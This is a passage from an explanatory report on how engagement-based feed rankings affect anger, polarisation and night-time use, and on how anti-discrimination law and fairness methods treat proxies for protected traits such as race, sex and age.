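In early 2023, Twitter ranked its main feed by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the first ten tweets that this ranking would have shown each of 806 American users with the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users answered questions about every tweet, in random order. The table gives the differences between the two sets, measured in standard deviations, and a positive figure means that the engagement ranking scored higher.

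| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The engagement ranking also chose tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the other side than those in the chronological feed, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Its political tweets made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about the party they opposed. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological feed. For political tweets, the proxy objective conflicted with what users said they wanted.

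Milli and colleagues then built each user a timeline of the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisanship than the engagement timeline. The fall in partisanship came almost entirely from dropping tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own party fell, while hostility towards the opposing party stayed about the same. Readers' feelings about the two parties did not differ significantly between the two timelines. Ranking by what people say they want would therefore also leave some harms out of account. The researchers avoided most of this problem by breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility, though they had only twenty tweets per person to choose from.

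Users gave these answers right after reading each tweet, so they are evidence of immediate reactions, not lasting attitudes. The chronological tweets were also an imperfect baseline, because Twitter's ranking had already influenced whom people followed.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why people engage with posts they don't want. The researchers asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Users' own values correlated moderately with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30 on average), but negatively with the values that X's ranking promoted (−0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans).

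In a study by Epstein and colleagues, the posts people liked and reposted mostly matched their values. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly more often to posts that conflicted with their values. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who argues with a post may be shown more posts like it. The study did not test this by experiment. It had 961 labelled actions from 149 people, and if about 7% of those were replies, as in its data overall, the findings on replies are based on about 65 replies.

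### Replacing the ranking with chronological order

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) found that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. There was no detectable change in their political attitudes or affective polarisation (dislike of people who support the other party). According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, the same collaboration found no effect on attitudes from removing reshared posts or showing less content from like-minded sources.

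In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out that switching a ranking off cannot show that it has no political effect, because some effects may remain after it is gone. They could test switching the algorithm both on and off because X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, they paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before it began, 76% of them had been using the algorithmic feed. The table gives the effects of switching feeds in percentage points.

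| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thinks the criminal investigations of Donald Trump are unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

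Switching the engagement-ranked feed on had statistically significant effects on all the reported outcomes except affective polarisation, party allegiance and well-being. Switching it off had no significant effects. On an index that combines the political questions, switching the feed on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved them by 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.04 either way, which rules out an equal and opposite effect of −0.12.

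Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to whom people follow, since someone who switches the ranking off after years of use still follows the accounts it helped them find. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organisations accounted for 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 27% in the chronological feed, while political activists accounted for 27% and 22%. Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones. Users new to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in their chronological feeds. Among the minority of participants who let the researchers record their feeds, switching the ranking on led to 60% more posts by conservative accounts in the chronological feed.

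The estimated effects of switching on the engagement-ranked feed come from only 1,206 people, all of whom had earlier chosen the chronological feed. They were older and better educated than the other participants and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways the surveys did not measure. The shift in opinion seems to have happened mainly among Republicans and independents.

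Gauthier and colleagues randomised exposure to X's whole algorithm, including any adjustments the company made for other reasons, so the experiment does not establish that the engagement objective caused the move towards conservative opinions. Nor is such a move a harm in itself. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), considers the shift a by-product of attention, since the most engaging political posts at the time happened to be conservative. The figures on likes fit this explanation, but they would also fit a deliberate boost for accounts that were already popular.

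### Moving hostile posts up or down

To isolate the effect of one kind of content, researchers have to change how much of it people see without otherwise changing the ranking. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did this on X, without the company's help, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feed before it appeared on the screen.

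*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a 2024 preprint, reports an experiment with 1,256 participants on X in the months before the 2024 presidential election. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four counted as hostile, and such posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw. Participants used their ordinary feeds for three days. For the next week, a browser extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added extra ones to others', while control groups kept X's own order.

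People who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both estimates are imprecise, with ranges of 0.2 to 4.1 and 0.2 to 4.8 degrees. The researchers detected no difference between Democrats' and Republicans' responses. The shift is about as large as the change in American attitudes over three years, according to Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025).

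Participants also rated their anger and sadness while using the feed. Anger fell by 5 points out of 100 and sadness by nearly 4 when the feed showed fewer hostile posts, and both rose by similar amounts when it showed more. These differences did not appear in the survey after the experiment, so the effects probably faded quickly.

The group shown fewer hostile posts provides a fairly direct test of an omitted cost, because the extension kept X's ranking but in effect added a heavy penalty for hostility. X's usual feed made people more hostile to their opponents than this altered feed did. It is harder to say how much hostility the engagement objective adds. Political posts in this experiment drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. An objective that rewards engagement would therefore favour hostile political posts only because they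 are political.

Other studies have found a stronger link between hostile content and engagement. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* that posts about political opponents drew more engagement on Facebook and Twitter, though they describe the evidence as correlational. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) cite a field experiment by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others as causal evidence that toxic content raises engagement. The link may be stronger for insults than for the broader mixture of attitudes that Piccardi and colleagues studied.

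Demoting hostile posts also did not significantly reduce the time people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted posts. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of posts, compared with 5.0% in the control group. Engagement was slightly lower on every such measure, so a larger study might find a small commercial cost.

### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues used the same method on Facebook, Reddit and X, over six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives:

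- "Uprank Bridging" moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced political posts with ones in which, for example, a liberal takes a typically conservative position.
- "Diverse Approval" replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
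- "Add News" inserted stories from 95 credible news sources across the political spectrum.

Averaged over the five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees out of 100, partly because participants grew cooler towards their own side, which not everyone would count as an improvement. All five estimates were reductions in polarisation, but only those for "Add News" (0.044 standard deviations) and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (0.042) were statistically significant.

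The average result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers had named ten primary outcomes in advance. If no ranking had any effect and the outcomes were independent, at least one of the ten would reach that threshold about 40% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation because the five estimates point in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues found a similar effect. However, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the organisers' summary, reports that short surveys placed in the feeds showed no effect. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, the in-feed surveys showed effects at least as large as those in the final survey.

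Averaged over the five rankings, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, although "Diverse Approval" reduced it there. The rise suggests that X's existing ranking did not maximise time spent on the platform, and that X could have made its users less polarised while increasing their active time, at least on desktop computers.

Participants with the altered feeds reported slightly fewer good experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. "Add News" and "Challenging Stereotypes" accounted for most of this decrease. Both replaced or diluted posts that people had chosen to follow, and news is often unpleasant. "Add News" had the largest estimated effect on polarisation and one of the largest on users' dissatisfaction, while "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" did not significantly worsen people's experience. The experiment found no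 significant effect on well-being, empathy between the parties, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

### Videos that told people to go to sleep

A recommender learns from the responses to its own recommendations, so a temporary change to a feed can affect later recommendations. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign against late-night use that increased it. One of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, had 28 celebrities record videos of under about 30 seconds. The celebrities spoke to viewers as if to a friend and reminded them that it was late and time to sleep.

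Like LinkedIn's feed, the platform ranks by a weighted score of predicted actions. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, it added a bonus, b, for a random 10% of its users:

score = f(user, video, context) + b

The bonus applied only to the reminder videos, only between 1 and 5 a.m., and only until the user had received one reminder. It made a reminder more likely to appear but did not guarantee it. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users who were eligible for the bonus with 100,000 who were not. About 18% of the eligible users and 2% of the others received a reminder.

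Eligible users spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time on it overall. These averages include everyone eligible, most of whom never received a reminder. If the reminders caused the whole difference, people who received one because of the bonus used the app 93% more at night. That is a very large effect for one short video, since a typical user receives about 400 a day. Among people who did not open the app at night during the campaign, the two groups used it equally, as expected if the bonus worked as intended.

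Eight weeks after the campaign ended, eligible users still spent 3.6% more time on the app at night. Their total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference disappeared.

Luo and colleagues think the platform had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. A recommender that rarely shows a person celebrity videos collects little evidence about whether that person likes them, so the low estimate can persist. The bonus interrupted this cycle by showing people a celebrity. When they watched, the platform recorded their interest and, after its next updates, showed them more related material. Luo and colleagues call this "forced exploration". The platform's score had no term for sleep, so watching an actor's plea to go to bed was treated as a sign that the viewer enjoyed watching that actor.

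The contents of people's feeds partly support this account. During the campaign, the share of gaming videos in eligible users' recommendations rose by 3.9% relative to the control group, anime by 2.2% and celebrity entertainment by 1.5%, while books fell by 2.4% and current affairs by 1.8%. The categories that celebrity fans had tended to receive gained the most. Users also became more likely to watch what the platform recommended, but this increase did not follow the same pattern. It probably would have if the celebrities had merely advertised their own kind of entertainment. People did not watch more live broadcasts, which the short-video ranking does not control, so the campaign does not seem to have made them like the app more in general.

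Some of the evidence fits less well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity entertainment's share was only 0.6% higher, while gaming's was still 3.9% higher. The platform's scores also depend on the time of day, so people who use the app more at night might receive more games and less news for that reason alone. Luo and colleagues report that the share of celebrity videos rose most among users who had previously received a moderate number of them, as their theory predicts, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

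Random assignment makes the rise in night-time use hard to dispute, though its cause is less certain. Nobody measured how long people slept or how they felt, so it is unknown whether the rise harmed anyone. A company that judged the campaign by how many people watched a reminder would have called it a success. If the test had ended with the campaign, it would have shown the rise in use but not that the rise persisted afterward.

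### The weight of an angry reaction

A small change to Facebook's ranking objective reportedly reduced harm. Facebook lets people respond to a post with a like or an emoji such as "love", "sad" or "angry". From 2017, its ranking counted each emoji reaction as five likes, according to internal documents described in The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. The company reasoned that choosing an emoji takes more effort than clicking "like" and so indicates a stronger response. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that by 2019, Facebook's data scientists had confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

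According to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, Facebook cut the weight of an angry reaction to that of four likes in 2018, and eventually to zero. The company's data scientists found that users then received less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence", while their activity did not change.

In a simplified example, one post has 300 likes and another has 100 likes and 100 angry reactions. If a like counts for one point and an angry reaction for five, the second post scores 600 and ranks first. If angry reactions count for nothing, it scores 100 and ranks second. The Cato Institute objects to blaming Facebook's formula for rage, because "love" had the same weight as "angry" and people used it 25 to 30 times as often. That is a fair point about the feed as a whole, but the few posts that mostly made people angry still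 ranked higher than they would have if angry reactions had carried no weight.

Removing the angry reaction differs from deleting gender or age, because the reaction was part of the score that Facebook maximised. Once its weight was zero, predicting an angry reaction no longer affected a post's score, whereas proxies for gender still improve the predictions of a model without gender. Angry people also comment and share, so infuriating posts could still score well on the other terms. If the reported improvement is real, those terms offset only part of what such posts lost.

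Facebook had earlier tried to demote bad posts by cutting their scores, in some cases by half. According to Nieman Lab, a few posts had scores as high as a billion, so they stayed at the top even after their scores were halved. One employee wrote of the worry that "civic demotions" were not working.

The evidence is much weaker than the evidence from the published experiments. It comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the press accounts omit the size of the reductions and the method behind them. Facebook may also have changed other parts of its ranking around the same time.

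### Why some experiments found effects and others did not

The published experiments on politics fit together better when the direction of the change and the outcome are set side by side.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Affective polarisation | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranking switched off | Up to 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
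| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | Ranking switched off | 7 weeks | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | Ranking switched on | 7 weeks | No detectable change | More conservative |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down or up | 1 week | Fell or rose | Not reported |
| Stray and colleagues, three platforms, 2024–25 | Five new rankings | Up to 6 months | Fell slightly | Not reported |

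Affective polarisation changed only when researchers targeted particular kinds of content. Switching a feed to chronological order changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, the switch showed users fewer uncivil posts but more political and untrustworthy ones.

The effects are also so small that a study can miss them and report a null result. Gauthier and colleagues estimated the effect of switching the ranking off with a margin of error of roughly 0.03 standard deviations on a combined measure of polarisation and party allegiance. Stray and colleagues found an effect of 0.027 in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The two measures are not identical, but Gauthier and colleagues' study could easily have missed an effect that small.

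For political opinions, whether an experiment switches the ranking on or off seems to matter most. Every experiment that switched a ranking off found no effect, and the only one that switched a ranking on found a shift. People may keep following accounts they discovered through the ranking, which would explain the null results on Meta's platforms. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who left Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. That result fits the same explanation, because leaving a platform removes the accounts a person follows as well as the ranking. But no experiment has switched a ranking on for Facebook or Instagram users who had been without one, so the difference could equally come from the platform. X is unusually political, and on average Stray and colleagues' new rankings increased time on X but reduced it on Facebook and Reddit.

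Longer experiments did not find larger effects. Showing people fewer hostile posts for one week made them about 2 degrees warmer towards their opponents, while using the other rankings for up to six months narrowed the gap between the parties by 1.5 degrees. The experiments tested different changes and used different measures, so the results don't rule out a slow build-up, but they give little support to the idea that a small weekly effect simply adds up over the years.

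### Harms without causal evidence

Gauthier and colleagues found that switching X's engagement ranking on or off had no significant effect on well-being, and Stray and colleagues found no significant effect from replacing the rankings of three platforms. Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers, although most people use social media on their phones. Both studies covered American adults, so they provide little evidence about teenagers, who are at the centre of the public debate about engagement ranking and mental health.

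The evidence on misinformation is mixed. Facebook's internal documents link a change in its ranking objective to a fall in misinformation, but removing the ranking increased untrustworthy content on both Meta platforms studied. None of these experiments found that engagement ranking made people believe more false things. The one experiment that measured support for political violence found no significant change. The Chinese experiment shows that a recommender can increase late-night viewing against its operators' stated aim, but not whether viewers lost sleep or became compulsive users as a result.

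The effect of engagement ranking on what people write remains untested. Every experiment changed the feeds of a small share of users, while politicians, journalists and other authors kept writing for the ordinary ranking. If engagement ranking has made posts angrier over the years, both the control group and the users with a new feed read posts it had helped shape. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform changed its ranking for everybody, because authors would have a reason to write differently. To test this, a platform would have to change the feeds of whole communities, including the people who write the posts.

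## Which correlated inputs it is wrong to use

A statistical test can show that a ranking model uses an input that correlates with gender, but not whether the model should stop using it. Almost every useful input correlates with some protected attribute, so a platform that dropped every correlated input would have almost nothing left to rank with. In data on a million users, a standard significance test detects any correlation above about 0.002, yet a proxy that weak would bring back only 0.0004% of a gap that depended on gender alone. There are also many protected attributes. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act names 14 kinds of discrimination, and the list is only illustrative, according to the California Court of Appeal's *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023).

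A strong correlation isn't decisive either, as the example of the sickle-cell test showed.

Hellman (2025) argues in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* that "proxy" has a descriptive sense and a normative one. Calling an input a proxy in the descriptive sense means only that it is connected in some way to a trait. In the normative sense, it means that people should treat a decision based on the input as if it were based on the trait. Such a decision needs a much stronger justification, but it may still be acceptable, since there are sometimes good reasons to decide by sex or age.

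Hellman compares this with voting by proxy. Someone can vote in a club member's place if the member appointed them, whether or not the two are similar, because a vote should express the member's own choice. Similarly, which inputs count as proxies for race or sex depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects those traits, and people disagree about both.

### Leaving the trait out

One position is that a decision is fair if nobody bases it on the protected trait. President Trump's Executive Order 14281 expresses this idea by describing equal treatment as guaranteeing "equality of opportunity, not outcomes" (quoted in Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act*, 2026). An operator can follow this rule by leaving out the trait and not looking for substitutes, and is not held responsible for every inequality in society.

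American constitutional law extends the rule to proxies that someone chose on purpose. In 1979, the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for state jobs, when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court held that the preference was not sex discrimination unless legislators had adopted it "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it.

Hellman replies that if a proxy requires intent, machine learning would almost never involve one, because training finds substitutes for removed inputs without anyone asking for them. A model could then produce the same list as a sexist manager, but only the manager would have discriminated. Hellman also describes an employer, Jack, who sincerely rejects race as a reason for hiring but unconsciously sees a Black applicant as less qualified. Jack has discriminated by race if discrimination depends on what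 caused his decision, but not if it depends on his own reasons. Anyone who thinks he discriminated should hesitate to require intent before calling a model's input a proxy.

Requiring intent can also make it wrong to use a proxy chosen to help a disadvantaged group, which some critics of the requirement dislike. For example, a university might favour applicants whose parents did not attend college in order to admit more Black and Latino students. In July 2025, US Attorney General Pam Bondi told organisations that receive federal funds that it is unlawful to choose neutral criteria as proxies in order to help or harm people with a protected trait. Hellman considers the law on this point unsettled.

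### Predicting through the trait

Prince and Schwarcz drop the requirement of intent. They object to an input when it predicts the outcome because of its link to the forbidden trait. One example is membership of a Facebook support group, which is predictive because of its link to a genetic disease. This explains why the sickle-cell test is acceptable.

Hellman's counterexample is a bank whose model never receives race but uses postcodes to predict who will repay a loan. Postcodes would still predict repayment even if the model received race, because they also reflect wealth and income. By Prince and Schwarcz's definition, as Hellman reads it, the postcode is therefore not a proxy, even though the model leads the bank to refuse a disproportionate number of Black and Latino applicants.

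A defender could answer that an input can be partly a proxy. The bank could keep the part of the postcode's weight that reflects wealth and remove the part that reflects race. But that would not satisfy someone who objects that past discrimination helped create the differences in wealth.

Hellman once proposed, and then criticised, a definition in which an input is a proxy if past injustice explains its correlation with the trait. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson defends a related account that does not require a present-day correlation. Both accounts cover the postcode but probably not the support group, because people with a genetic disease would seek each other out in a just society too.

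### Judging the results

Another position is that the inputs matter less than who ends up with the loans, homes and interviews. Lehman (2026) calls liability for unequal effects an important tool against housing discrimination in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*. Outsiders can often measure results without seeing the model, as Global Witness did with Facebook's job advertisements.

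The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) now objects to this approach in its own rules. Those rules allowed a landlord or lender to defend a practice by showing that it served a legitimate need. The summary in Compliance Alliance's *HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026) therefore overstates them by describing them as presuming unlawful discrimination whenever results differed between groups.

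A better objection is that groups sometimes differ in ways that ought to affect the result. Doctors recommend the shingles vaccine for people over 50, so a pharmacy that advertised it equally to all ages would waste most of the money it spent on those ads. Somebody has to decide which differences justify unequal results, and they cannot decide that from the results alone.

### What using an input expresses

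Hellman's own view combines causes with social meaning. Hellman argues that race and sex deserve special protection because treating people differently by either is more likely to demean them than treating them differently by, say, the first letter of their surname. On this view, an input is a proxy in the normative sense if the trait helps cause the decision through that input and using the input conveys a message similar to that of using the trait itself.

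Hellman counts Wellesley, a women's college, as a proxy for sex because marking down its graduates has much the same meaning as marking down women. Postcode is a less clear case, but it is plausibly a proxy for race because many people associate it with redlining. Having parents who did not attend college is not a proxy for race, even if a university chose it to increase diversity, because using it does not demean anyone in the way that using race might.

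This view is harder to apply to proxies that combine many inputs. In the American crime data, 58 inputs together formed a strong proxy for race, and a music service can infer gender from thousands of plays. Such combinations have no public meaning, and the operator may not know they exist. Yet a woman who loses a job interview because of one is no better off than a woman who loses it because she attended Wellesley. One could reply that excluding women is demeaning however it happens, but that makes the wrong depend on the result rather than the input.

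### Treatment and impact, direct and indirect

In American law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, and disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. The nearest European terms are direct and indirect discrimination.

Suppose a recruitment site ranks 1,000 applicants for a programming job, half of them women, and the employer interviews the top 100. The legal category depends on how the site ranks the applicants.

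| How the site ranks applicants | US employment law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| It lowers every woman's score | Disparate treatment | Direct discrimination |
| A manager makes it mark down women's colleges to keep women out | Disparate treatment | Direct discrimination |
| It learns from past hiring to mark down women's colleges | Usually disparate impact | Arguably direct discrimination |
| It favours unbroken employment, and women get 30 of the 100 interviews | Disparate impact, unless justified | Indirect discrimination, unless justified |

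American and European law differ most when the site learns by itself to mark down women's colleges. American courts generally look for intent before they find disparate treatment. There may be exceptions for very close proxies. Hellman cites a 1992 appeal ruling that suggested treating a rule against wheelchair users as "constructive" disparate treatment of disabled people. European law does not require intent. In the Dekker case of 1990, the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct discrimination, since only women could be refused for that reason. Weerts and colleagues argue that an algorithm can likewise discriminate directly if it uses a proxy inseparable from the trait.

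The category determines which defences the employer has. In the last row, an American employer would have to show that unbroken employment is job-related and a business necessity, while a European employer would have to show that requiring it is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. An employer that discriminates directly can normally rely only on narrow exceptions, such as a theatre's need for a woman to play a particular role.

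Both systems also leave a gap because, as Zuiderveen Borgesius points out, AI can sort people into new groups that do not correlate with any protected trait. Most discrimination statutes would not apply to this sorting, even if it reinforced social inequality.

### US federal policy in 2026

Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, told federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed this liability from its regulations for organisations that receive federal funds, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). In January 2026, HUD proposed withdrawing its housing rules on disparate impact, and the proposal was still pending when Lehman wrote in late April.

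The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a final rule for lenders on April 22, 2026. The rule removes the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, from the main credit discrimination regulation, effective July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The bureau had never before said that the underlying law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, excludes disparate impact, and most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). It is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

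Agencies cannot abolish the disparate impact doctrine by themselves. Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. The Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims in housing by five votes to four in 2015, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026). Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) warns lenders that they remain liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, and advises them to concentrate on disparate treatment and proxy discrimination.

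That advice makes the definition of a proxy more important. When lenders were liable for unjustified unequal effects, it mattered less whether a court called the postcode a proxy for race or a neutral input that harmed Black borrowers. Under the new credit rule, a lender's liability could depend on which description the court accepts.

### Advertising by age in California

California's Unruh Act prohibits intentional discrimination by businesses, and unequal effects alone do not violate it. In the Liapes case, which concerned the direct use of protected traits rather than a proxy, a 48-year-old woman alleged that Facebook had kept life insurance advertisements from her, including one sent only to men aged 30 to 49. The appeal judges, who had to assume at that stage that her allegations were true, let the case proceed. They reasoned that tools that explicitly use age and gender are not neutral,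 and that a company's wish for profit does not excuse discrimination. They also noted that a distinction by age can be lawful if a strong public policy supports it, as with higher savings rates for older people.

Two people over 60 have brought a similar case against Google, complaining that advertisers used its tools to direct certain insurance and banking advertisements to younger people. On June 11, 2026, a judge in Santa Clara County allowed the claim to go ahead, with damages of at least $4,000 per violation if it succeeds. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Google, the judge accepted that businesses may charge age groups different prices but treated advertising differently. The foundation replies that if a bank may offer an account for older people, it must be free to tell them about it. Google has asked the Court of Appeal to intervene, and its petition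 was pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Google LLC v. Superior Court of California* (2026).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Application for Leave to File Amici Curiae Brief* (2026) gives examples such as Medicare plans for people in their early 60s and a diner's discount for older customers. These show that advertising by age can be reasonable, but they are less persuasive for the advertisements in dispute, because a 65-year-old may well qualify for an ordinary bank account or insurance policy and loses something by not hearing of a good offer. Knowing that a system uses a protected trait directly is not enough to tell whether it should. Hellman makes this general point with the minimum driving age, which discriminates by age in the descriptive sense but is not wrong.

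The Interactive Advertising Bureau and Network Advertising Initiative's *Application for Permission to File Brief of Interactive Advertising Bureau, Inc* (2026) adds a privacy argument. A health company that can advertise by age does not need people's browsing or purchase histories, which reveal much more about them. If advertisers lost access to age, they could use those histories to reach much the same audience. Because the Unruh Act does not cover unequal effects alone, using this proxy might even be legally safer than using age. Older users would then miss the same advertisements, and companies would collect more data about them.

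### Holding a trait in order to test for bias

A company that wants to check its rankings needs data on the trait, which the law may forbid it to collect. The EU's GDPR bans the processing of several kinds of data, including data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The ban doesn't cover age or sex, so Meta could measure the gender skew in its job advertisements, as the Dutch equality body expected, but it would need an exception to measure skew by ethnicity.

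The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of "high-risk" systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. They may process data they are otherwise banned from using if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. High-risk systems include those that place targeted job advertisements or filter applications, but not ordinary social media feeds. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

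American credit rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants about race or sex, except for mortgages and voluntary tests of a lender's own compliance. A lender outside those exceptions can be liable for treating groups differently even though it has no reliable record of who belongs to which group.

Part of the conflict disappears if the law distinguishes storing a trait to check a model from giving it to the model. Someone who thinks fairness means not deciding by race can accept an audit that uses race, because the audit isn't used to decide anything about an applicant. The privacy risk remains, since a database of people's religions can leak or a hostile government can obtain it.

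Correcting a bias is harder to reconcile with that position than measuring the bias is. If an audit finds that a ranking puts Black applicants too low, a company that raises their scores is acting because of race. In the United States, it could face a disparate treatment claim for doing so. If it leaves the ranking unchanged, it could face a disparate impact claim under the laws that still recognise one.

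## Methods that replace deletion and what they cost

Nearly all the alternatives to deleting a protected attribute use it to build or adjust the model, even if the finished model never receives it. Some change the weights on the remaining inputs, while others change the embeddings, a single input suspected of being a proxy, or the order of the finished list.

### Training with the attribute and then neutralising it

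An operator can stop other inputs from absorbing an attribute's effect by keeping the attribute in the training data. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed this for models that set prices or decide who is eligible for something. In a linear model, the operator first trains on everything, including the attribute S, which gives the weights in Y = a + bS + cX. The operator then scores every person as if they had the average value of S, written S̄:

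score = a + bS̄ + cX

The weight on X is c, not the c + bd that a blind model would learn, and nobody's own S affects their score. If the model isn't linear, the operator can score each person once with S = 1 and once with S = 0, then average the results:

score(X) = E[Y | X, S = 1] · P(S = 1) + E[Y | X, S = 0] · P(S = 0)

The formula for a blind model takes an average weighted by P(S = 1 | X), which is an inference about each person's S from X. Using P(S = 1) as the weight for everyone removes that inference. Lindholm and colleagues propose this second average for insurance prices.

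Pope and Sydnor tested their method on data from an American programme that predicts which unemployed people are likely to use up their benefits. They report that it can eliminate proxy effects and keep more accuracy than banning contentious inputs, such as postcodes and credit scores, would.

The method removes a trait's influence when the trait predicts clicks only through its correlation with S, and keeps it when the trait itself affects clicks, as the earlier example of two job platforms shows. On the platform where clicks depend only on S, a blind model gives 80% of the places to users with S = 1, through a trait that has no effect on clicks. A model trained with S gives that trait no weight, so every user scores 7% and both groups have the same chance of seeing the advertisement, but the click rate among viewers falls from 8.8% to 7%. On the platform where clicks depend on the trait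 itself, the scores stay at 8.8% and 5.2%, and users with S = 1 still fill 80% of the places. In a linear model, the remaining gap between the groups' average scores is c times the difference in their average X.

Yang and Dobbie apply the method to their invented population of 100 people, in which 80% of Black people and 30% of white people have a criminal record. They also try a variant that trains only on white people and applies the resulting weights to everyone. The table gives the predicted risk of missing a court date.

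| Model | No record | Record | White average | Black average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
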